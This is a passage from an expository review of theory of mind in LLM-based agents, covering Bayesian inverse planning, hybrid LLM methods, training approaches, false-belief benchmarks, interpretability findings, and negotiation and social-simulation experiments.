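| He knows and wants to come | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.47, gives the posteriors. Before Ben left, Nora thought he was most likely planning to stay. Now the most likely explanation is that nobody has told him about the party. Mentioning it would take her a few seconds, and there is about an even chance that it is news to him, so telling him is worthwhile.

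The posteriors then become the priors for the next observation. If Ben answers "Yes, I know", that rules out the first hypothesis. If he was equally likely to say this under the other two, the probability that he does not want to come rises to 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.11), or about 0.78, and Nora might decide not to press him.

The same action can be much less informative in other circumstances. If Ben always collects his daughter at this hour, his chance of leaving is perhaps 90 per cent under every hypothesis. The likelihoods cancel out, so the posteriors equal the priors and Nora learns nothing about what he thinks of her party.

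Cognitive scientists such as Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum get the likelihoods from a model of how a person chooses actions, which assumes that people act more or less rationally given what they believe and want. They then use Bayes' rule to infer a person's beliefs and desires from their actions, a procedure called inverse planning. This general approach to explaining how people understand each other is known as Bayesian theory of mind. Its predictions have closely matched people's judgements in simple settings, such as guessing which food truck a student prefers from the route she takes.

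The agent has to infer beliefs and desires together. Ben might leave because he doesn't know about the party or because he doesn't want to go. His departure alone is strong evidence that at least one of these is true, but not for either one in particular.

Bayes' rule guarantees consistent probabilities, but only for the hypotheses on the list. If Ben has gone to fetch a present he left in his car, and Nora's list includes only more likely explanations, all of them are wrong, yet her posterior probabilities will still add up to 1. The researcher in a food-truck study can list every possibility in advance, but nobody can do that for a simulated town, where people leave rooms for all sorts of reasons.

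### Letting an LLM propose the hypotheses

An LLM is good at thinking of reasons someone might leave a party, but it may weigh them inconsistently. John Muchovej, Amanda Royka and colleagues tested this in a paper in the workshop proceedings that Alon and colleagues edited. They had GPT-4o predict which of two containers of fruit a character would go to, given what the character liked and believed. They also gave it the character's choice and had it infer the likes and beliefs. If GPT-4o had used a single model of the character for both tasks, its inferences should have followed from its predictions by Bayes' rule. Its direct inferences did not correlate positively with those calculated from its predictions.

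Hybrid methods therefore divide the work between the LLM and ordinary code. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have an LLM generate hypotheses about what a person wants. The LLM also estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action if each hypothesis were true. After the person acts, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

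In one test by Gelpí and colleagues, a character walks through a set of rooms with three restaurants. At first, only the Chinese restaurant is in view. The character walks on until the Japanese restaurant is visible, finds it closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food. Someone who keeps track of what the character could see will conclude that Japanese food was the first choice and Chinese the second. GPT-4o gave this ranking a probability of 1.2 per cent when asked directly and 11.9 per cent when prompted to reason step by step, while the hybrid gave it 48.4 per cent. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the character turned back anyway, the hybrid gave the same ranking only 0.3 per cent.

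Gelpí and colleagues then tried ten routes and seven LLMs, and compared the answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The hybrid's answers correlated with the observer's for all seven LLMs, while the answers to direct questions did so for none. Several smaller LLMs supplied usable likelihoods but could not do the arithmetic, so having code apply Bayes' rule helped them most.

Another test is closer to a simulated town. Carol is planning a surprise birthday dinner for her colleague and wants to find out what food Alice likes without asking her. She watches Alice choose a meal four times. Alice picks the Thai food she enjoys only once, and the other three times she eats something plain because she is ill or has little choice. GPT-4o on its own put 62 per cent of the probability on hypotheses that Alice prefers plain or comfort food. The hybrid discounted the meals she had little choice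 about and gave 37 per cent to two of her real preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

Someone still has to decide which mental states the calculation should include. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automate this decision in *AutoToM*. The program starts with the smallest model that might answer the question and enlarges it only if the answer remains uncertain. It scores each model as follows:

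U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures uncertainty and is zero when one answer is certain, and alpha is a small penalty for complexity. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. The first model includes only the state of the roses and what she might have observed. It gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so H is 0.693, and subtracting a penalty of 0.04 from −H gives a score of −0.733. Because this is below the program's threshold of −0.693, the program adds Kavya's goal and her next action. She wants to make a beautiful bouquet and begins arranging the roses, which makes sense only if she thinks they are fresh. If extra variables are not enough, the program also adds earlier parts of the story.

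Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM answered 81 per cent correctly, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o, the LLM it uses. A version in which researchers specified the variables by hand scored 83 per cent. Current LLMs are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these comparisons do not show how much a hybrid would improve on an LLM alone today. A lasting advantage of hybrids is that a researcher can read the hypotheses and likelihoods and find the one that caused an agent's mistake.

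Hybrids also inherit the LLM's faults. Zhang and colleagues report that the LLM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. Gelpí and colleagues warn that it may propose stereotypes. If every explanation it offers for a poor character's behaviour involves dishonesty, the agent will infer dishonesty, because Bayes' rule only weighs the hypotheses it is given.

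### Training for social reasoning

Researchers can also change the LLM itself. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate correct answers. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce its own answers and reward the correct ones. Both approaches have improved LLMs' scores on theory-of-mind tests, but it is harder to show that the LLMs reason better about people.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) tried both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on several sizes of the LLM Qwen. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of every size, and in the larger models it also produced clear written reasoning about who knew what. Models with three billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) or fewer improved almost as much on many tests, but their written reasoning became impossible to follow. Supervised fine-tuning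 matched or slightly beat reinforcement learning on several tests, even on stories with four levels of nested belief. A model can evidently score well on these tests without spelling out what each character believes.

The LLM may learn a shortcut. If the correct answer in the training stories is usually the place where the object was before someone moved it, the LLM can score well by naming that place. It will then be wrong about a character who watched the move through a window. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title about training with reinforcement learning. Researchers have continued to look for training that avoids the problem, as in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) and *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026).

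Training can also build on inverse planning. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a method in which a planning program estimates how likely a person's actions are, and the LLM's rewards come from these estimates, so nobody has to label the training examples with what the person really believed. After training, the LLM infers the person's beliefs in a single step, without working through each hypothesis separately.

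Trained abilities have two drawbacks for social simulation. First, a researcher can delete a reflection prompt from an agent and rerun the simulation to see what changes, but cannot delete an ability that training has spread through the network. The researcher can instead run the simulation on the original LLM, but that may differ from the trained one in other ways too. Second, if one LLM supplies every character, training changes all of them, including any meant to be poor judges of other people.

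### What it costs in a town of twenty-five

In a town the size of Smallville, with 25 agents, giving each agent a partner model of every other agent takes 25 × 24 = 600 first-order models. A second-order model represents what one agent thinks another believes about someone, such as what Nora thinks Ben believes about Maria, or about Nora herself. Each partner could have beliefs about 24 people, which makes 600 × 24 = 14,400 second-order models. A third level would take 14,400 × 24 = 345,600 more.

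Each model also needs updating. Gelpí and colleagues used twenty hypotheses in some of their tests, and their full method makes a separate LLM request for each one. At that rate, updating all 600 first-order models once would take 12,000 requests. Yang and colleagues paid two to three dollars per conversation with GPT-4, which covered only one agent's model of the other. A town of 25 has 300 pairs, so one conversation per pair would have cost $600 to $900. LLMs of that quality are much cheaper now, but the number of models still grows faster than the town's population.

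Most of these models would never affect anything. Nora needs a model of Ben when she is deciding whether to tell him about the party, but she may never need one of a neighbour she only nods to. A program could create a partner model when two agents first have dealings and update it only when they meet. It could add second-order models only in situations that depend on them, such as keeping a surprise party secret. AutoToM similarly saves work within a single inference by discarding unlikely hypotheses early. Keeping them used 53 per cent more text and left accuracy about the same.

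### Four misconceptions

Ramira van der Meulen, Rineke Verbrugge and Max van Duijn also advise against using theory of mind all the time. In a paper in the same proceedings as the fruit experiment, they describe four misconceptions about building it into AI systems, which they deliberately exaggerate. They were writing mainly about systems that work with people, but all four misconceptions apply to simulated agents.

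An agent doesn't need theory of mind, let alone an advanced kind, for every social interaction. People rely on familiar scripts until something doesn't fit, and van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems do the same. In their example, a colleague in a hot office asks you to open the window, and you get up without thinking because that is what people do when a room is hot and someone asks. Then you notice that your colleague is sitting closer to the window than you are, and you begin to wonder why they asked you. They also say that going beyond third-order theory of mind brings little further benefit. In a simulation, relying on scripts would save money and might also be more realistic, since an agent that analysed the motives behind every greeting would not behave much like a person. But the program needs some way to notice that a script has failed, and this may itself require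 some attention to what the other person wants.

Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether human theory of mind is modular, and much of the evidence suggests that it arises from several processes in different parts of the brain. This weakens the argument that an AI system should have a theory-of-mind module because humans have one. Van der Meulen and colleagues consider a distributed design more realistic, though they don't think a single module is bound to fail. A separate component in Concordia is still useful for experiments because a researcher can remove it, but its success would not be evidence that the human mind has a corresponding part.

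Theory of mind also varies. People differ in culture and personality, and an AI system perceives the world very differently from a person. Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that people need to learn how a particular system works, and that the system needs to take the human perspective. Agents in a simulated town may instead be too alike if they all run on the same LLM, so a method that lets Nora predict Ben may fail with a real person.

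The last misconception is that current AI systems already have theory of mind. Van der Meulen and colleagues accept that LLMs do well on standard tests but question how far the scores apply to social life. In most tests, the LLM reads a story as an outside observer, and its training text is full of stories about other people's thoughts. A participant like Nora has to realise, without being asked, that it matters whether Ben knows about the party. She then has to work out the answer from what she has seen and speak to him before he reaches the door.

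## Whether agents track another's mind or only the conversation

When an agent in a simulated negotiation says "I can see that the start date matters to you", it may have worked out what its partner wants, or the partner may have just mentioned the start date. The transcript would be the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers change one detail that should affect the answer, or one that should not, and check whether the answer changes, a method they first used with short stories.

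### Altered stories

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 had answered 93 per cent of his false-belief questions correctly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) equates this with the level of a nine-year-old. Nobody had trained GPT-3.5 for this, and Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as it learned language. But stories like Sally and Anne's are common on the internet, usually with the answers, so GPT-3.5 might have been repeating text from its training data. For the study Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Kosinski also added versions of each story in which the character's belief is true, and counted a task as solved only if the LLM got every version right. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent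 of these tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children.

Tomer Ullman showed how easily GPT-3.5 went wrong. In one common story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as though she would trust the label. It had apparently learned how such stories end without learning that people believe what they see.

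Newer LLMs handle most such changes, especially those that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote fourteen new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that no LLM could have seen them in training. Claude got full marks on ten with reasoning switched on and on only four with it switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it changed its answer as soon as the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes LLMs more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

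*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini became less accurate on theory-of-mind questions when researchers pushed them to reason for longer.

Among the LLMs that de Haan and colleagues tried, GPT-5 earned half marks on two of the other four stories, and every other score on those four was zero. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude took this for a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would presumably see that the flower was gone as soon as he walked in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. A person skimming the story might well make the same mistake.

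Researchers also use programs to generate large numbers of stories in which characters enter and leave rooms, move things and send each other messages. When one such program, ExploreToM, searched for the hardest stories, GPT-4o answered as few as 9 per cent of the questions correctly. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested newer LLMs with an adapted version of the program that left out this search. To pass an item, an LLM had to answer every question about the story correctly. On 440 items involving false beliefs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed between 77 and 84 per cent. Two older and smaller Claude models passed 10 per cent or less. All of these LLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

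An LLM can also track another's mind too well to resemble a person. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that someone else will look there, even when they understand that the other person doesn't know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested LLMs for the same bias, using a story in which a character believes that an object is in a blue container although it is now in a red one. GPT-5 put the chance that the character would look in the blue container at about 100 per cent in every condition, showing no such bias. GPT-4o was erratic, and in some conditions its answers were either entirely right or entirely wrong.

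### One theory or many separate answers

An LLM could answer all these questions correctly and still lack a theory in Premack and Woodruff's sense, a single system of inferences that covers new cases. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested directly for such a system in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a theory of mind must be coherent, abstract and consistent. Their experiment with containers of fruit tested consistency, and GPT-4o's inferences about a character did not follow from its own predictions.

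To test coherence, Muchovej and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether a character would choose a box beside him or a basket about fifty steps away. It did this for all 243 combinations of what he likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there. They compared its predictions with those of a simple program in which people weigh what they want and believe against the effort of getting it, and with versions that ignored his desires, his beliefs or the effort. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full version best. This is weak evidence on its own, because the box is the right answer in 85 per cent of cases. But the predictions also matched the full version better than they matched the rule "always choose the box", so GPT-4o must sometimes have chosen the basket when he had reason to go there.

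The test of abstractness moves the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, so waiting replaces walking, and action and romance replace apples and oranges. Every fruit story has an exact counterpart, so an LLM that used one theory for both should answer them in much the same way. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its inferences about the character's beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but those about his desires hardly did (0.18). Some mismatch is reasonable, since most people would find it harder to wait an extra 85 minutes than to walk fifty steps, but that cannot easily explain why beliefs carried over so much better than desires.

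Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient test of consistency, which does not assume that GPT-4o follows Bayes' rule. When they gave GPT-4o back the likes and beliefs it had inferred from a choice, it often did not predict that choice.

They ran these tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect other LLMs to fail in similar ways but did not test any. GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved so differently in the experiment with the blue container that we can't assume the result holds for current models. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number predicts many of an LLM's answers suggests that the strongest LLMs of 2026 are more consistent, at least in their own estimates. It doesn't show whether they are equally consistent about what someone else thinks.

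### Beliefs inside the network

Researchers can also look for representations of other people's beliefs in an LLM's internal activity. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small LLMs false-belief stories and trained probes on their activity. The probes could separately detect what the main character believed and what was true. The LLMs used this information to answer questions, since their answers changed when Zhu and colleagues altered the activity the probes had identified, even on kinds of question not used to train the probes.

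Bortoletto and colleagues later found that larger LLMs represent beliefs more reliably. In line with Ullman's results, they also found that rewording the prompt, even in irrelevant ways, shifted the models' representation of the character's belief, while the representation of the real situation stayed stable.

Neither study shows whether an LLM has machinery specifically for minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this with three kinds of problem that share a structure. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner then drives it to Juniper Lane, either after she leaves or while she watches. The second replaces Alice with a photograph of the truck, taken before or after the move. The third is a short Python program that either copies a list or gives the same list a second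 name, then changes the original. The copy keeps the old value, much as Alice keeps her old belief when she misses the move.

Sahin and colleagues studied the attention heads of the LLM Qwen2.5-14B. These small components bring information from earlier words to the word the LLM is processing. The researchers ran the LLM on two versions of a problem, copied the output of one head from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads and found two groups. Heads about two-thirds of the way through the network detect whether a record, such as Alice's belief, still matches the current facts. Later heads then retrieve either the old location or the new one.

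Largely the same heads registered a mismatch for beliefs, photographs and code, and the correlations between their effects ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. The signals were also partly interchangeable. When Sahin and colleagues added the signal for an outdated photograph while the LLM was processing a story about Alice, it shifted the answer slightly more than the signal for an outdated belief did. The signal from Python code was about three-quarters as strong. Transfer in other directions was weaker. In people, by contrast, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs or maps.

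The LLM treats Alice as it would a photograph, but this does not rule out a theory of mind. The definition identifies theory of mind by what it achieves, and a general method for tracking outdated records can meet it when the record is a belief. The marble program works in the same way. Sahin and colleagues also note that they have not ruled out additional machinery specific to beliefs.

The more serious limit for a simulated town is that each of their stories has only one outdated record, so they did not test whether the heads can keep Alice's belief apart from a different false belief of Bob's. A related study by Prakash and colleagues gives some reason to think an LLM can do this. It describes a mechanism called a lookback, in which the LLM attaches the same marker to a stored piece of information and to the later point where that information is needed, then retrieves the information by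 matching the markers. A further signal, which depends on whether one character can see what another does, controls whether a change enters the first character's belief.

### Negotiations with a known answer

In all these experiments, the LLM reads a story that states what each character saw, but a negotiator has to rely on what its partner chooses to reveal. The negotiations in Li and colleagues' *Mind or Message?* are useful because the researchers know exactly what each side wants, while each negotiator can only infer what the other wants.

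A program generated 40 scenarios, each with five issues and five possible outcomes per issue, for 3,125 possible deals per scenario. Each side could gain up to 100 points, spread differently over the issues. On one issue, the two sides want opposite things and care equally. On two others, one side cares more than the other, so they can gain by trading. On a fourth, which Li and colleagues call the compatible issue, both want the same outcome and only have to notice that they agree. The fifth matters little to either side.

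Because the program has both tables of points, it can also calculate how good any deal is. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would give one side more without giving the other less. Suppose a job candidate can gain up to 40 points from working at home and up to 10 from a bonus, while the employer can gain up to 10 from having her in the office and up to 40 from paying no bonus. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 25 points. If she works at home and gives up the bonus, each gets 40. The halfway deal sounds fair but is not Pareto optimal, and each side would have to know what the other cares about to find the better one.

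Li and colleagues had agents from two families of LLM negotiate each scenario four times, swapping which family played which side and either telling the agents to be honest about their priorities or allowing them to mislead. Of the 160 pairs, 154 (96.2 per cent) reached a deal, after about six turns on average. Only one of those deals (0.7 per cent) was Pareto optimal.

A deal fails that standard if it could be improved by even a single point, so Li and colleagues also measured the share of available joint points the deals left unclaimed, and how often the agents chose the best outcome on the compatible issue. For comparison, they calculated the results the two sides would get by picking at random among the deals both would accept.

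| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint points left unclaimed | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents did slightly better than chance on joint points, but their results on the other two measures were statistically indistinguishable from random choice. In more than three-quarters of their deals, they missed an outcome that both wanted. Honest pairs left 19.5 per cent of the points unclaimed and pairs allowed to mislead left 21.6 per cent, so deception was not the main reason for the poor results.

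### Questions about a frozen transcript

To find out what the agents could infer about each other, Li and colleagues saved the transcripts of all 160 negotiations and then put 2,880 probes to a single LLM. In each probe, they gave the LLM the list of issues, a private table of points and the transcript, and asked it to report on one of the negotiators. They used nine versions of the probe, each for both sides of every negotiation. Since the transcript contains all the evidence about the partner, any systematic difference between the answers to two versions must come from whatever else differs between those versions.

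In the basic version, the prompt addresses the LLM as one of the negotiators. The LLM identified the partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess among five issues, so the transcripts contain information about what the partner wants and the LLM extracts some of it. It recognised the compatible issue 36.9 per cent of the time, and its estimates of the score at which the partner would walk away were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. It was almost as confident when it was wrong about the top priority as when it was right.

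The LLM did no worse when the prompt addressed it as an outsider than when it addressed it as the negotiator. Li and colleagues take this to mean that having negotiated gives no advantage over reading someone else's transcript. This is unsurprising for an LLM, since in the probe it is reading a transcript in both cases.

Some details of the text had small effects on the LLM's inferences. When Li and colleagues had the partner's messages rewritten in an assertive tone, without changing any offers, the LLM identified the top priority 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for an accommodating tone. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change this figure. However, the LLM's estimate of the partner's walk-away score was about one point higher when the partner was described as senior, although seniority had nothing to do with the real score.

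### Projection

The reader's own interests mattered much more. Li and colleagues gave an outside LLM reader the same transcript twice, once with a private table that matched the partner's real priorities and once with one that opposed them. The reader's own table contains no evidence about the partner, so a reader that relied on the evidence would give the same answer both times. But the LLM identified the partner's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time with the matching table and 51.6 per cent with the opposed one, a difference of 15.0 points.

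This is projection, which means filling in another's preferences with one's own when there is little evidence about the other's. A reader whose table matches the partner's can name the partner's priority correctly just by naming its own. Premack and Woodruff had the same worry about the chimpanzee Sarah.

Guessing another person's preferences from your own works fairly well when most people want similar things. It works poorly in these negotiations because the program that generated the scenarios ensured that the two sides never had the same top priority. Nobody told the LLM this, but it had the whole transcript to correct its first guess.

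Projection does not explain every error either. Li and colleagues set both sides' walk-away scores at 30 per cent of the maximum, so a negotiator that assumed its partner's score matched its own would have been right. The LLM's estimates were far off, perhaps because the probes drew its attention to the table of points rather than to its own walk-away score.

In a simulated town, inhabitants with similar personas will therefore seem perceptive about one another even if they are only projecting, and the researcher may not notice until two of them want different things. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar and opposed preferences. They also suggest having the agent commit to a hypothesis about its partner before it sees its own table. In a framework such as Concordia, where a separate component can query the model about what Ben wants, a researcher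 could do this by leaving Nora's own goals out of that component's prompt.

### Predicting a mistaken partner

One version of the probe asked a second-order question: what does your partner think your top priority is? Li and colleagues compared the LLM's answer with the one it had given to the first-order question from the partner's side. The two matched 72.5 per cent of the time, although the partner's belief was correct in only 51.2 per cent of cases.

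Suppose an employer talks mostly about salary but cares most about location. The candidate will probably conclude that salary comes first. If asked what the candidate believes, the employer can correctly answer "salary", even though the candidate is wrong. The figures imply that this happened quite often. To reach 72.5 per cent overall, the LLM must have matched at least 44 per cent of its partner's false beliefs, even if it matched every true one.

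Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation much better than the mind behind it. Both sides can read the transcript, which shows what each has claimed to want, so an LLM can answer both questions from it without separately modeling anyone's private preferences. This conclusion describes the results fairly but slightly understates the second-order answers, because working out what someone will conclude from what you have said to them is a large part of second-order theory of mind, in people too.

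The bigger problem is that the same LLM answered for both sides. When its prediction of the partner's belief matches the partner's stated belief, the match may only show that the LLM interprets the transcript the same way both times. The two sides have different private tables, which should make their answers differ, but nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the 72.5 per cent comes from using one LLM. Having a second LLM answer for the partner would show this.

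Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single reader is a limitation and call a second reader the obvious replication. They do not name the LLMs, so it is hard to say how the results apply to the strongest current ones. Their scenarios are artificial and involve only two agents who never meet again. What an LLM reports about its partner may also differ from what influenced its moves in the negotiation, so the quality of the deals matters as separate evidence. Pairs with more accurate partner models reached the best outcome on the compatible issue somewhat more often (26.7 per cent against 18.8), but Li and colleagues did not manipulate accuracy, so this does not show that greater accuracy produces better deals.

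### People miss shared interests too

Someone who wants to simulate people might reply that these failures are a good sign, because people often miss the best deal and an agent that always found it would represent them poorly. Human negotiators tend to assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want, even on issues where both want the same thing. Psychologists call this the incompatibility bias, and Li and colleagues included the compatible issue partly because of it.

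This argument has some merit, and GPT-5's freedom from the curse of knowledge shows that more accurate agents can be less human. But Li and colleagues did not have people negotiate the same scenarios, so nobody knows whether people would miss the compatible outcome as often as the agents did, in 76.6 per cent of deals, or far less often. The agents' results on this issue also look like chance, as one would expect if they had not thought about it at all. That makes the results weak evidence that the agents believed their partner wanted the opposite. Researchers could test for this belief by checking whether the agents describe the issue as a conflict, or ask for something in return when they give the partner what both of them want.

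The cause of the failure matters when someone uses the simulation to predict the effect of a change. Suppose a company wants to know whether its managers would reach better deals if both sides stated their priorities honestly. In Li and colleagues' simulation, honesty made a difference of only 2.1 points, which is small enough to be chance. But if people miss shared interests because they wrongly expect a conflict, honest statements might correct that expectation and help much more. The simulation would then have reproduced the failure, but the company would draw the wrong conclusion about how to fix it.

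### When one writer knows everything

Li and colleagues' agents had to guess what their partners wanted, but in many simulations a single LLM request produces the whole conversation, so the model writes each character's lines with access to the other's secrets. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference this makes by running each of 90 social situations in three ways. In the first, a single LLM knew both characters' private goals and wrote the entire scene. In the second, two separate agents took turns, and each knew only its own character's information. The third also used separate agents, but each could see the other's goals and secrets. Zhou and colleagues call these agents mindreaders.

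For each method, they ran 450 simulations with GPT-3.5 and 450 with Mixtral, and had GPT-4 rate how well the characters achieved their goals. The single writer and the mindreaders both scored higher overall than the ordinary agents.

In one situation, two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, try to find out whether they have a friend in common. When a single LLM wrote the whole scene, the friend's name came up on average 13 per cent of the way through the conversation, compared with 39 per cent when separate agents played the strangers. In one scene written by a single LLM, a character asks a stranger out of the blue whether he knows Jacob, and he does. The LLM could see both lists when it wrote the question, which a reader might take for a lucky guess or unusual social skill.

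The effect was different in bargaining, where a single LLM that wrote both buyer and seller had them agree on a sale 94 per cent of the time. Separate agents did so 30 per cent of the time and tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. The mindreaders, who knew the other side's goal, still scored significantly lower than the single writer. A single writer takes neither side and can steer both characters towards agreement.

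Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on scenes by a single writer to see whether it would become a better separate agent. Its sales rate rose to 93 per cent, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to ask strangers about specific people, as characters in the scripted scenes did, but without the information that made those questions work. Most novels and plays are also written by an author who knows every character's thoughts, and LLMs may pick up some of the same habits from them. This might help to explain why Li and colleagues' agents agreed readily but understood each other poorly.

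Human evaluators found the dialogue written by a single LLM more natural than the wordy dialogue between separate agents. A researcher who chose the method with the more believable conversations would therefore choose the one in which neither character has to infer anything. Separate agents built on today's LLMs, which are far better than GPT-3.5, would probably find their mutual friends sooner. But a stronger LLM writing both sides would still have access to the answer before its characters find it.

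This affects even Smallville, the best-known simulation. Park and colleagues describe separate prompts for John's question in the garden and Eddy's reply, but Zhou and colleagues inspected the initial code and found that it generated conversations with a single writer. This was how the code worked, whereas contextual eavesdropping leaks private information by accident. The counts of who heard about the party may still be right, because each agent did take part in a conversation that mentioned it. But if the same prompt produced both Maria's invitation to Klaus and his answer, her words are no evidence that she judged what he would say. Zhou and colleagues propose that every simulation come with a short "simulation card" that states, among other things, how its conversations are generated and what each agent can see.

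## Whether agents act on what they infer

The results of a simulation come from what its agents do, so an inference about another mind matters only if it changes someone's behaviour. Suppose a researcher pauses the simulation as Ben heads for the door and asks Nora whether he knows about the party. She answers, correctly, that he probably doesn't. If she then lets him leave without telling him, the party has the same guests as it would if she had never thought about him.

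### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, or to identify the beliefs and intentions behind their behaviour. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. They argue that we can't assume, as we do with people, that LLMs will use their predictions, and that most tests of theory of mind measure only the literal kind.

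They had LLMs play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured functional theory of mind by regret:

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the agent earned in round *t*, and r\*ₜ is what the best strategy against this opponent would have earned. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, an agent that always plays paper has no regret. An agent that plays all three moves equally often averages 0 points per round, so its regret averages 1 point per round.

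The LLM Mixtral predicted its opponent's move 96.7 per cent of the time, but its regret was 0.54 per round. Playing the best reply to its own predictions would have reduced that to 0.05. The largest chat version of Llama 2 predicted 92.1 per cent of moves and had a regret of 0.86, only a little better than playing at random. Mixing the three moves evenly is the textbook strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it ignores what the agent has learned about its current opponent.

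Riemer and colleagues then told a newer LLM, Llama 3 70B, what the opponent's next move would be. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. A simple learning program that had to discover the opponent's habit itself had a regret of 0.08. Because the LLM was told the opponent's move, its remaining mistakes cannot have come from failing to predict it.

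This experiment shows that LLMs can fail to use a prediction, but success would not have shown much theory of mind. An agent can learn to play paper against rock without any idea of what its opponent believes or wants. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires an agent to behave as though it has a model of what others know and want, updates that model from what it observes, and uses it to make decisions. Testing for this requires a situation in which the best decision depends on what someone else believes.

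### From a belief to a prediction

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of LLMs and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The LLM has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might alert the LLM that someone's point of view matters.

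Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| LLM | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All five LLMs almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but they were much worse at working out what followed from that. Scores far below 50 per cent suggest that an LLM was repeatedly making the same mistake rather than guessing. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When prompted to think step by step, it gave the same answer, reasoning that the neighbour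 would be in danger without accounting for the fact that the neighbour could not see the snake.

LLMs have not improved steadily on this test. The last three in the table reason before they answer, and they judged behaviour better than the other two. But GPT-5, the newest in the table, did worse than o1-preview, a model about a year older. GPT-5 is no longer current, so these scores may understate what today's best LLMs can do.

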